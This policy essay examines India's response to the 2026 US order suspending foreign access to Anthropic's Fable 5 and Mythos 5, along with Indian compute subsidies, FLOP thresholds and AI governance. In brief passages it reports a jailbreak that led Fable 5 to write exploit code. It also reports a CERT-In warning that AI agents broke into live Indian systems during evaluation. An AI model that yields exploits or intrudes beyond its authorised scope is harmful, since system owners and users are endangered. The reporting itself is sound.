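In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general sale and instead gave it to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. The first partners included Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase but no Indian organisation, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

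Indian ministers took the danger seriously. That month the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, joined by Vaishnaw, told bankers at a meeting to protect their systems against the model. In May the securities regulator set up a task force on similar tools. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic to ask for places in Glasswing, arguing that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. This was a good argument, because a flaw that Indian engineers miss may expose companies in other countries.

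On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including India. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 of these countries, which the Financial Times got from an unnamed source. India is the only country on the list that is not rich.

### The June order, step by step

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), was for users who already had Mythos Preview.

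On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, because American export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. It therefore applied to Indian engineers in California as well as Indian companies in Mumbai. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from all its customers. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

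The government's letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave eight other models the same exploit task, and all of them succeeded, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were sound, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from China.

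The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the fault so that the control could end as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026). Two weeks later, on 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the control on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for customers worldwide on 1 July, with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

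Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. The next day it said access to both models was restored, but did not make clear whether that included foreigners.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which ended the export licence requirement for both models. Financial Express therefore appears to be wrong in attributing the delay to a US decision to keep export restrictions on Mythos 5. Access still depended on a list of approved users, which Anthropic settled in consultation with the US government. India had no licence to apply for, so to get the model it had to persuade both Anthropic and Washington.

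### Which Mythos did India have?

Reports from June disagree about what India lost. Financial Express wrote that Indian companies and government agencies already had Mythos and were evaluating it. The Deccan Herald columnist also thought India had just gained access. But Business Today (2026) had explained on 3 June that new organisations would have to pass security checks first, and The Indian Express described the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, as only "in contention".

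Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, from about 8 June, names the model as Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 was not public until the following day. A few Indian organisations, which Anthropic has not named, therefore most likely had access to Mythos Preview. Some may also have had Mythos 5, but for three days at most. The Indian government probably had neither, because its officials spent July asking for access.

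| Model | Released in 2026 | Withdrawn in June | Known Indian users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | No | A few unnamed organisations, from June |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes | None confirmed before the order |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes | Ordinary customers, until 12 June and again from 1 July |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Not yet released | One company in Jaipur, by its own account |

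The distinction matters because the order did not cover Mythos Preview. With Mythos 5, Indian organisations mostly lost access they had expected to get. The loss of Fable 5 was more concrete but less serious for security. Pankit Desai, who runs the Indian cybersecurity company Sequretek, thought it would hardly make a difference.

### India asks to be let in

Within two days of the order, a senior Indian official said the government would raise the issue of access at a diplomatic level (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). The official seemed fairly relaxed and said the longest-lasting damage would be to Anthropic's own revenue.

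At the Pax Silica summit in Washington, Krishnan argued that India could not build public services on a model that might become unavailable overnight, and he asked how the United States planned to make itself a reliable supplier. The US assurance he later reported covered "trusted partners". Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary who leads Pax Silica, was vaguer, telling ANI that the talks touched on national security and that the United States would continue a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models to India and other partners (*US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026)). Neither government has published a definition of a trusted partner, and in June even the closest US allies had received no exemption.

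On 30 June, Indian government sources told ANI that Washington wanted to place some restrictions on AI before it spread widely. They did not criticise this. They said the effects on cybersecurity could be far-reaching and that India was supporting its own models for strategic autonomy.

Meanwhile CERT-In set up a "war room", as IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) calls it, where staff used other AI models to look for flaws in important code. Krishnan described this as a dry run for Mythos. He said the substitutes had about 60–70% of Mythos's capability, a figure newspapers have often repeated. However, Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), which reports the speech where he seems to have first used the figure, gives 60–70% as the share of the testing that existing models could do. A model that handles two-thirds of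 the tests might still miss the flaws that only Mythos can find, which are the ones that worry banks. Krishnan did not name the models or say what measure he used.

After months of pressing for access, the government got Mythos in the autumn. By early November CERT-In was running small, controlled experiments with it, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, which does not specify the version. Officials limited the tests because they didn't want to expose sensitive government data to a model on someone else's servers. They also kept the substitutes, which Aaj Tak's *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos, सरकारी पोर्टल को मिलेगी फुल सिक्योरिटी* now puts at 80–85% of Mythos's capability.

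One recent reason for the caution was CERT-In's warning in October that AI agents had broken into live Indian systems, many of them during "research and evaluation activity", as Mint's *India issues first ever AI agent cyber-attack warning* reported. The agency did not identify the developers, but The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, one of which was helping India with its defences.

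Access has since become easier, at least formally. On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass a verification programme, with separate tiers for different uses. Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced on 21 November that it had the model, but did not disclose its tier or what it had run. In December, Anthropic announced that it would open a small laboratory in India in early 2027 and described its existing work with CERT-In, including practical workshops (Business Standard's *Anthropic to launch frontier AI lab in India to support development goals*).

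### Sovereign AI and Chinese models

The June order strengthened the case of Indians who want the country to build its own frontier models, a goal usually called sovereign AI. Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of Sarvam AI, wrote that anyone whose main technical advantage has "external control loops" has to accept being vulnerable. His company would benefit from the conclusion, but he is right about the risk. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year. The government asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, according to *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar).

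The June order strengthened the argument for Indian models, but money remains the main obstacle to building them. Paras Chopra, who founded the Indian laboratory Lossfunk, called a model of Fable's class "a compute and funding game", and India has far fewer processors than the leading companies. Mint judged Sarvam's to be the only Indian foundation model worth noting, and said it was untested at the scale that global companies need. Even the Deccan Herald columnist who saw the order as a wake-up call considered complete independence from foreign frontier models unrealistic for now.

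Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, are available immediately, and no foreign government can switch them off. Financial Express reported that Indian companies were looking at GLM-5.2 and Qwen for these reasons and because they are cheaper. Lakshmi T (2026) reported in *Explained* that Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service through which developers choose among models, during the shutdown. This shows a shift among developers worldwide, but it is unclear how many Indian companies switched to them.

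Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian AI consultant, warned that the US government might read a widespread switch to Chinese models as a political signal. India could use the threat of a switch in bargaining, but would be uncomfortable carrying it out, because it distrusts China on most other technology and has just joined a group formed to reduce dependence on China. American controls will also do some harm to safety if they push Indian companies towards models that have weaker safeguards and cannot be recalled after release.

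### Proposals for an allied tier

Several Indian commentators would prefer fixed rules to favours. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Financial Express that India should ask for "allied-tier treatment", or at least a transparent system for trusted partners based on Pax Silica. Bindra proposed published tiers of eligibility, modelled on arrangements among NATO members and their partners, or within the Quad. He feared that case-by-case decisions would turn access into a bargaining tool between governments.

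Published criteria would be better than an order that arrives late on a Friday, because an Indian bank could check whether it qualified and plan accordingly. But they would create a system of tiers, as the AI Diffusion rule did. Narendran and Bindra object less to the ranking of countries than to India's uncertain rank. Moving India up would leave most developing countries where they were, or make their position more obvious. India would also have to offer something in return, probably tighter controls on who uses the models and tighter limits on Chinese technology.

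### Does the June order support the containment objection?

The American order gives a sceptic in New Delhi some reason to suspect that the United States is keeping the best hacking tool for itself while telling others that it is too dangerous for them. The American government cited safety but divided users by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone will attack a network. When it began to ease the restrictions, American organisations got Mythos 5 first. Bove reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which is a different aim from making it safe for everyone. The Indian Express also recalled a Financial Times report, published a week before the order, that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos to attack foreign networks.

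The cut-off hurt some defenders. Neehar Pathare, chief executive of the cybersecurity company 63SATS, said that Indian banks and financial technology companies had been designing automated tests around the models. He expected that without the models, repairs that could take hours would take weeks. He may be exaggerating, since nobody can have depended heavily on a model that was three days old, but a cut-off after a year of use would be much worse.

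The objection is weaker on motive, because the order looks more like a hasty response to a fault than a plan to keep other countries behind. It affected Britain and Japan as much as India, and Americans lost access to both models for two weeks, which a government trying to hold back its rivals is unlikely to have wanted. The order also ended once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, as Sacks had indicated it would. Still, other countries have good reason to worry when a government with this much control over supply acts hastily.

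The order was also very different from the limits that advocates of restraint have proposed. Washington imposed it unilaterally, and it restricted who could use the models while leaving Anthropic free to train the next one. Under a shared test before release, Fable 5 would have become available to both Indians and Americans or to neither. Anthropic similarly supports a government power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and set out in law, but argued that this order met neither condition. Indians angry about what happened in June could therefore demand a treaty with common rules as logically as reject one. The treaty would still need to limit what Washington can do alone, because otherwise the United States could cut off foreigners soon after a model passed the common test.

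### What the three readings can claim

The bargaining reading best explains India's response. It predicts that a government short of leverage will stay polite, ask for access and keep its alternatives open, and India did all three. India asked for entry to Glasswing, not for Glasswing to be abolished or opened to every country, and eventually gained it. However, there is little sign of what India gave in return, and Anthropic had its own commercial reasons to please its second-largest market. The delay also shows the limits of India's approach, since CERT-In was still starting its first small experiments when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

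Those who see India as a bridge can point to its tolerance of controls with a plausible safety purpose. Indian officials repeated Washington's concerns about misuse without mocking them, accepted that users should pass security checks, and were careful with the model once they had it. A country that thought safety was just an excuse would probably have behaved differently. But the officials' public requests were for India alone. As the only developing country on the Financial Times' list, India was well placed to ask that Kenyan or Indonesian banks be considered next, as a bridge would have done.

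The evidence for the amplifier reading comes from outside the government. Desai called the order the "weaponisation of technology", and because that charge can be tied to a specific date and two named products, it will persuade other governments more than an abstract complaint about gatekeeping. Indian ministers did not use the phrase while they were negotiating for access. They could do so later with little risk, for instance if Washington refused India the next model, and other governments could cite the case before India does.

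## Subsidised computing and the distance to the frontier

India's main response to its dependence on foreign chips and models is the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing for Indian developers. The mission's largest model so far with published training figures used less than a hundredth of the computation that a 10²⁶ FLOP limit would allow. A limit set at the frontier would therefore not constrain Indian developers soon, but a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP might, because at least two Indian groups are working on models about ten times that model's size.

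### Budget and spending

The Indian cabinet approved Rs 10,372 crore for the Mission over five years in March 2024. A crore is ten million, so this was about $1.25 billion at the time. Computing gets the largest share, Rs 4,563 crore or 44%, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, get Rs 1,971 crore, and start-up financing gets nearly as much. The five-year budget is less than 1% of what Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to invest in 2026.

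The government has been slow to spend even this. The Mission used only Rs 19 crore in its first financial year, to March 2025. The government then budgeted Rs 2,000 crore for the second year, cut that to Rs 800 crore, and allocated Rs 1,000 crore for the third. If the Mission spends all of the last two sums, it will have used about 18% of its budget by March 2027, three years into a five-year programme. The share may well be lower, since the Mission had received only Rs 401 crore by 9 February 2026, according to the blog veda.ng, which cites a parliamentary answer.

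### How a developer gets computing

Private companies own nearly all the processors that the Mission offers and rent them out through an online portal. MeitY asks companies to bid an hourly price for each type of processor. The lowest bid, known as L1, sets the price for that type, and other qualified bidders can join the panel of providers by matching it. After three rounds of bidding, the average L1 price was nearly Rs 115 per GPU-hour and the price for Nvidia's H100 was around Rs 140, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

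The government pays about 40% of the price and the user pays the rest. In a reply to parliament reported by Lokmat Times, Vaishnaw said users paid about Rs 65 an hour on average and Rs 92 (roughly a dollar) for an H100. Compared with the L1 prices, these figures imply a subsidy of 43% on average but 34% on an H100.

Start-ups, small companies, universities, students and government bodies can all apply. The Mission approves each project individually and allots it a number of GPU-hours. By March 2026 it had approved 190 projects. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* lists 78 for government bodies, 76 for start-ups and small companies, and 36 for academics and students. By July the total was 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, with 15 providers on the panel, according to a ministerial reply in Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission*. (Business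 Standard counted 14 providers in October.) The average project received about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 54 GPUs for a month.

### Idle processors

The first round of bidding brought in 18,693 processors, more than two-thirds of them H100s. The total passed 38,000 by December 2025 and 45,000 by June 2026, and the Mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, thought it could reach 100,000 by the end of the year. These totals count "onboarded" processors, some of which may not be running yet. In mid-2025 companies had offered 34,333 but installed only about 17,300, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*.

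Demand for the Mission's processors has been low so far. The 9.3 million hours sanctioned by July would keep 45,000 processors busy for less than nine days. The Rhodium Group, an American research firm quoted by Financial Express, said in October that nearly 80% of the processors were unused. It found that big Indian IT companies mostly deploy AI services on global clouds, few Indian start-ups train their own models, and most AI products used in India run abroad. Indian AI start-ups also have little money, having raised just $1.3 billion last year.

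India for now has more subsidised computing than its developers have taken up, which is awkward for the development claim. But the idle processors are scattered across the data centres of 14 or 15 companies, so they are little help to a developer who needs 10,000 in one cluster. India can therefore be short of computing for a large project even when small projects leave processors idle.

The government plans to let providers sell their spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. It has also changed the terms of the latest bidding round, which is for 10,000 more processors. Providers used to carry the risk that nobody would rent their machines. Now the government will buy five years of processor time from them and pass it on to applicants. At the average L1 price, running 10,000 processors for five years would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire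 computing budget. Users' fees would recover some of this if there were enough demand. Otherwise, officials must be expecting much lower prices or more funding.

A second phase of the programme, usually called Mission 2.0, could bring more money, but the cabinet does not appear to have approved one as of late November 2026. The case for it is hard to judge while most of the first budget remains unspent.

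### The models

The government has chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large models and eight for small ones, according to Business Standard's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission*. They include a speech model from Gnani.ai, a video generator from Avataar AI and the multilingual models of BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Developers keep the intellectual property.

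Sarvam's two models are the best documented. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes how the company trained them from scratch, entirely in India, on the Mission's processors, and published their parameters. Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few groups of parameters process each token (a word or part of a word). The larger model has 105 billion parameters but uses only 10.3 billion for each token, so it needs much less computing to train and run than its size suggests.

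Sarvam's two models are respectable. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave them 18 and 12 points respectively on its intelligence index in April, against 8 for Sarvam's previous model, which was built on a French one. Sarvam reports that the 105B model outperformed every other model it tested in Indian languages. However, the larger models it chose for comparison dated mostly from spring 2025, nine or ten months before the 105B model's launch. The 105B model beat them at searching the web but scored 45% on a test of repairing real software, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 66.6%. On these figures, Sarvam was most of a year behind in coding, and further behind the newest models.

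In November 2026 the Mission released three smaller models. EKA-1, from Soket, has 26.3 billion parameters and covers all 22 scheduled languages listed in India's constitution. Dhir 2B and 5B, from ZenteiQ, can run offline on a mobile phone. In Rediff's *IndiaAI Mission Boosts National Autonomy With New Indigenous AI Models* (2026), MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, says such models strengthen India's strategic autonomy. Users gain more independence from them than the developers do, because ZenteiQ trained its models on Google's processors.

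Indian developers have tended to deliver less than they announced. Das (2025) reported in *Sarvam likely to unveil India's maiden sovereign AI model by February* that Sarvam and Soket were each planning a 120-billion-parameter model, and that Sarvam would train its model on more than 17 trillion tokens. Sarvam's model had 105 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, and Soket's first model was less than a quarter of the planned size.

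In July 2026 Sarvam announced plans for a much larger model, with at least a trillion parameters, specialising in coding, cybersecurity and science. It would train the model on 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors and finish within six months, according to Financial Express' *Sarvam plans trillion-parameter AI model in 6 months*. In October its co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, said the model should be out in February but that the company was still setting up the cluster. Training takes three or four months once the cluster is ready, so February looks optimistic. Kumar puts the cost at $150–200 million in Mint's *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar*.

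BharatGen is also working on a trillion-parameter model, with an award of Rs 988.6 crore, about half of the Mission's budget for foundation models (The Hans India's *India Selects 8 Organisations, Including IIT Bombay, to Build Trillion-Parameter AI Model*). Soket hopes to build a model of that size eventually. On 1 December it announced a $27 million funding round led by the Mission (Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI*). MeitY would probably have to enforce any limit on training in India, and its own programme has now invested in a company that hopes to train at that scale.

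### How much computation this amounts to

The sanctioned hours give a first estimate of India's scale. An H100 working at about 40% of its top speed, which is typical for a large training run, does roughly 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. The total is therefore:

9.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10¹⁴ ≈ 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. On these estimates, all 237 Indian projects together received less computation than GPT-4 took, and about a fortieth of what Grok 4 took.

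A compute limit would apply to single training runs, so India's largest run matters more than its total compute. A standard rule of thumb estimates a run's compute by multiplying active parameters by training tokens and then by six. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* gives the active parameters for the larger model, and its technical report gives the other figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training run |
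|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3×10²³ FLOP |
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4×10²³ FLOP |
| EKA-1 | Not published; at most 26.3 billion | 7.5 trillion | Below 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP |

EKA-1 would have needed more computation than Sarvam 105B only if more than 16 billion of its parameters were active, which is unlikely for a model its developer calls sparse.

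Sarvam's training run used 7.4×10²³ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 135 times higher, and Grok 4's training compute is nearly 700 times higher. Sarvam's run would have taken roughly 515,000 H100-hours and cost a little under Rs 5 crore at the subsidised price. Sarvam must have spent much more than that on experiments, data and later training.

### When an Indian model would reach a limit

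If the largest Indian run grows by a constant factor each year, the time until it reaches a threshold is:

years = ln(threshold ÷ current run) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

With fourfold annual growth, reaching a 10²⁶ threshold takes ln(135) ÷ ln(4), or about 3.5 years. Fourfold growth is close to Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models. The table starts from Sarvam 105B, which came out in early 2026.

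| Threshold | Doubling each year | Fourfold growth | Tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's stricter class) | 3.8 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.1 years | 3.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 9.4 years | 4.7 years | 2.8 years |

With fourfold growth, an Indian developer would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the second half of 2029. This estimate has several weaknesses, most of which make the date too late.

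The growth rate is a guess, because two models released together are not enough to establish a trend. One large purchase could also cause a jump that no smooth curve would predict, and Sarvam's new cluster may be such a purchase. A Blackwell processor at 40% use does about 9×10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them could do between 7×10²⁵ and 9×10²⁵ FLOP in three to four months. That is just under the threshold, and Sarvam could pass it by using less precise arithmetic, which runs faster.

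Sarvam will probably use much less than that. If a tenth of the new model's parameters are active, as in the 105-billion model, and Sarvam trains it on 12 to 20 trillion tokens, the six-times rule gives 7×10²⁴ to 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP. Using the cluster's full capacity would take more than 100 trillion tokens, or an unusually large amount of later training in which the model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. But even the lower estimate is a tenfold increase in a year. If Sarvam's training compute then grew fourfold each year, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP around the end of 2028.

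BharatGen's allotment does not fit the official total. Analytics India Magazine's *BharatGen’s ‘Recipe’ for Building a Trillion Parameters Indic Model* reports that the consortium has access to nearly 14,000 processors, which would use up the official 9.3 million hours in four weeks. At the L1 price for an H100, BharatGen's award would buy about 70 million hours, which again comes to roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. The official total therefore probably leaves out some of the biggest allotments, and 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP may be a serious underestimate of what the government has promised. BharatGen will also have to pay for data, staff and failed runs, so its final model should use only part of the 10²⁶ FLOP.

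The estimate could also be too high. Developers may not have used all the hours the government sanctioned, many projects don't train large models, and some of the processors are slower than an H100. The government has ordered its own machine for Delhi, but this would add little computing power. Its peak speed is about 1.1×10¹⁸ operations a second, so at 40% use it would take about seven years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

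### What a limit at the frontier would cost India

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is now below the frontier, since Grok 4 passed it in 2025. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold each year since then, they will exceed 4×10²⁷ FLOP by early 2027, about 50 times the most that Sarvam's cluster could do in four months. A cap fixed at 4×10²⁷ FLOP would leave Indian developers room for years of growth and let them narrow the gap with the frontier.

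Kumari similarly suggests in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that India could use a period of slower frontier development to expand its computing, build models for local needs and improve its security. India's distance from the frontier, which MeitY's sources gave as a reason not to pause, is an equally good reason not to object when the leaders pause.

India's own developers therefore give it little reason to reject a limit that applies only to frontier AI, but such a limit could still harm Indians who don't train AI models.

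### How a limit could still reach India

An Indian negotiator could object that thresholds may come down. Sarvam's next model may already reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can amend that figure. Epoch AI estimates that, as training methods improve, the computation needed to train a language model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. A regulator concerned about a particular dangerous ability would therefore have to keep lowering a FLOP threshold. If a 10²⁶ threshold fell threefold each year while the computation used in Indian training runs grew fourfold each year, Indian runs would reach the threshold in about two years instead of 3.5.

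This is a good objection to a threshold that others can change without India's consent, but a poor one to limits in general, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train. India could ask for a vote on any change to the threshold, or for a threshold based on tested abilities, with FLOP used only to decide which models to test. Either would protect Indian developers better than staying out and having American or European rules applied to their exports.

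Imported hardware is a more immediate concern. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told parliament that India's computing system "draws on globally sourced GPUs", and an official statement in News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026) noted that these are made mainly in one country. India has approved 12 semiconductor projects, but the plant Tata is building in Gujarat will make chips several generations behind those in an H100. Rationing of imported chips could therefore stop an Indian training run well below any threshold. Under the US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, Sarvam's 10,000 Blackwells would have used up nearly half of India's three-year national allowance. India could safely sign only an agreement that guaranteed chip supply below the threshold, because a threshold alone doesn't protect a country that can't buy chips.

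A limit on releasing models could also hurt Indian companies that only use them. Sarvam's Token Factory, launched in November, sells access to open-weight models from Google and from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, alongside its own. Companies that use these models could lose their supply if a treaty barred developers from publishing the parameters of their strongest models. Kumar already worries that developers might close their models for commercial reasons: "Maybe next quarter we will find that Chinese models have become closed." Sarvam also relies on foreign models in its own research, having used Claude to write the reference answers for its test of Indian languages and Google's Gemini to judge the results.

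India could still use the open models already public, but it would lose access to the next generation. Every other country without a frontier developer would share that loss, and India could reasonably ask for compensation on behalf of them all.

American cloud companies lease roughly 60% of India's data-centre capacity, by Rhodium's figures. The Federal describes a debate over whether India should host foreign AI companies, given the demands on its power and water. If an American developer trained a frontier model in an Indian data centre, a treaty would probably cover the training run even if no Indian company took part. The developer might then build elsewhere, and India would lose some of the investment it has sought. Inspectors might also want to enter data centres in India, which any Indian government would find sensitive.

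Once the Mission's providers can sell computing to anyone in the world, a foreign developer could also rent thousands of India's idle, subsidised H100s from them at commercial rates, perhaps to avoid a limit at home. India would then have to make providers identify their large customers and report unusually big jobs. That would be a modest burden compared with a cap on Indian models, and it would give other governments a reason to want India in the agreement, because otherwise 45,000 processors, most of them idle, would be in a country that had made no commitment about who could use them.

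## India's own safety rules and testing capacity

India could more easily persuade other countries to accept a mandatory test for frontier models if it could run one itself. To do that, it would need a law that lets officials require the test, and staff who know how to carry it out. The government has been working out how much legal authority and testing capacity it wants since early 2024, when it briefly claimed the right to approve AI models before their release.

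### The March 2024 advisory

On 1 March 2024, MeitY told online platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to users in India. It also asked them to warn users that a model could be wrong, label synthetic content, and guard against bias and threats to elections. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a rushed foray into regulation.

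MeitY issued its AI advisory a few weeks before a national election, in response to an answer Google's Gemini gave a journalist who asked whether Modi was a fascist. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) presents the advisory as part of a wider tightening of control over foreign technology companies before the vote.

Advisories are not binding under Indian law, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out, but few companies would want to annoy MeitY by ignoring one. The ministry had not explained what counted as under-tested, or what a company would have to show to get permission. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, soon said that start-ups were exempt. On 15 March MeitY issued a new advisory without the permission requirement,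 according to IPRMENTLAW (2024).

*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) takes the withdrawal as a sign of agile policy. A less flattering explanation is that MeitY had claimed the right to approve products it couldn't test. The advisory didn't contain a protocol for testing frontier AI, though Modi had called for one less than three months earlier.

The episode is weak evidence of India's attitude to restraint, because MeitY was worried about biased or embarrassing answers before an election, not about weapons or loss of control. It did show how unpopular prior approval would be with the industry. The following year, a government committee writing national AI guidelines advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary.

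### What "innovation over restraint" means

An earlier draft of those guidelines, published in January 2025, had a different emphasis. Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* quotes the draft's conclusion that "harm mitigation should be the core regulatory principle". The draft also proposed baseline voluntary commitments for highly capable or widely used systems.

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new committee to write the final version. Its chairman was Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who had advised on the *International AI Safety Report*. The result, MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), rests on seven principles, or sutras:

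1. Trust is the foundation: without it, people will not adopt AI.
2. People first: humans should have final control of AI systems "as far as possible".
3. Innovation over restraint.
4. Fairness and equity: AI should not discriminate, and its benefits should reach marginalised groups.
5. Accountability: each developer and deployer should have clear responsibilities.
6. Understandable by design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow.
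7. Safety, resilience and sustainability: systems should detect faults early, withstand shocks and use resources sparingly.

The committee explained the third principle in one sentence: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this is a tie-breaker. If two rules for medical AI would prevent the same number of injuries, but one would let hospitals use the technology a year sooner, the principle favours the faster rule. If the slower rule would prevent more injuries, other things are no longer equal and the principle does not settle the matter.

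The principle applies only when other things are equal. Advocates of limits on frontier AI believe the dangers are too large for that condition to hold, so the principle does not answer them. But delegates from other countries may quote the slogan without its condition, because the slogan is easier to remember. The principle's origin also suggests a narrower purpose, since the committee adapted all seven principles from an August 2025 report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, on the use of AI in finance by banks and lenders.

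The committee's choice of what to regulate matters more for restraint. It wrote that India's general approach is to regulate applications of AI through the relevant sectoral regulators, not the underlying technology. The central bank can supervise a lending tool, but no sectoral regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that nobody has yet applied to anything, which is the stage at which a capability threshold would apply. The Guidelines therefore created no domestic counterpart to the thresholds that India and other governments had planned in Seoul to develop.

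At the launch of the guidelines, MeitY's S. Krishnan said that the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, summed up India's approach as "Do No Harm", according to The Hans India's *India AI Governance guidelines to ensure safe, inclusive tech adoption unveiled* (2025). Sood's description would allow far more regulation than Krishnan's, though the two men probably didn't see a conflict.

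### Voluntary measures and loss of control

MeitY's committee relied mainly on voluntary codes of practice, technical standards and self-certification, with no penalty for companies that decline. It proposed to reward those that take part with official endorsements, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under lighter rules. It also hoped that competitors, civil society and parliamentary committees would put pressure on companies. Some measures could become mandatory as the industry matures.

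The committee also recommended a national database of AI incidents, where companies could report failures confidentially and without fear of punishment. This may encourage companies to disclose honest mistakes, but one with something serious to hide could choose not to report it.

In December 2025 the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) stated that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This is true only where an existing law already restricts the use. Indian law covers a good deal, including impersonation by deepfake (a realistic fake video, image or recording), but the committee also found gaps. For instance, it wanted the government to review the law against prenatal sex selection because AI models that analyse medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus.

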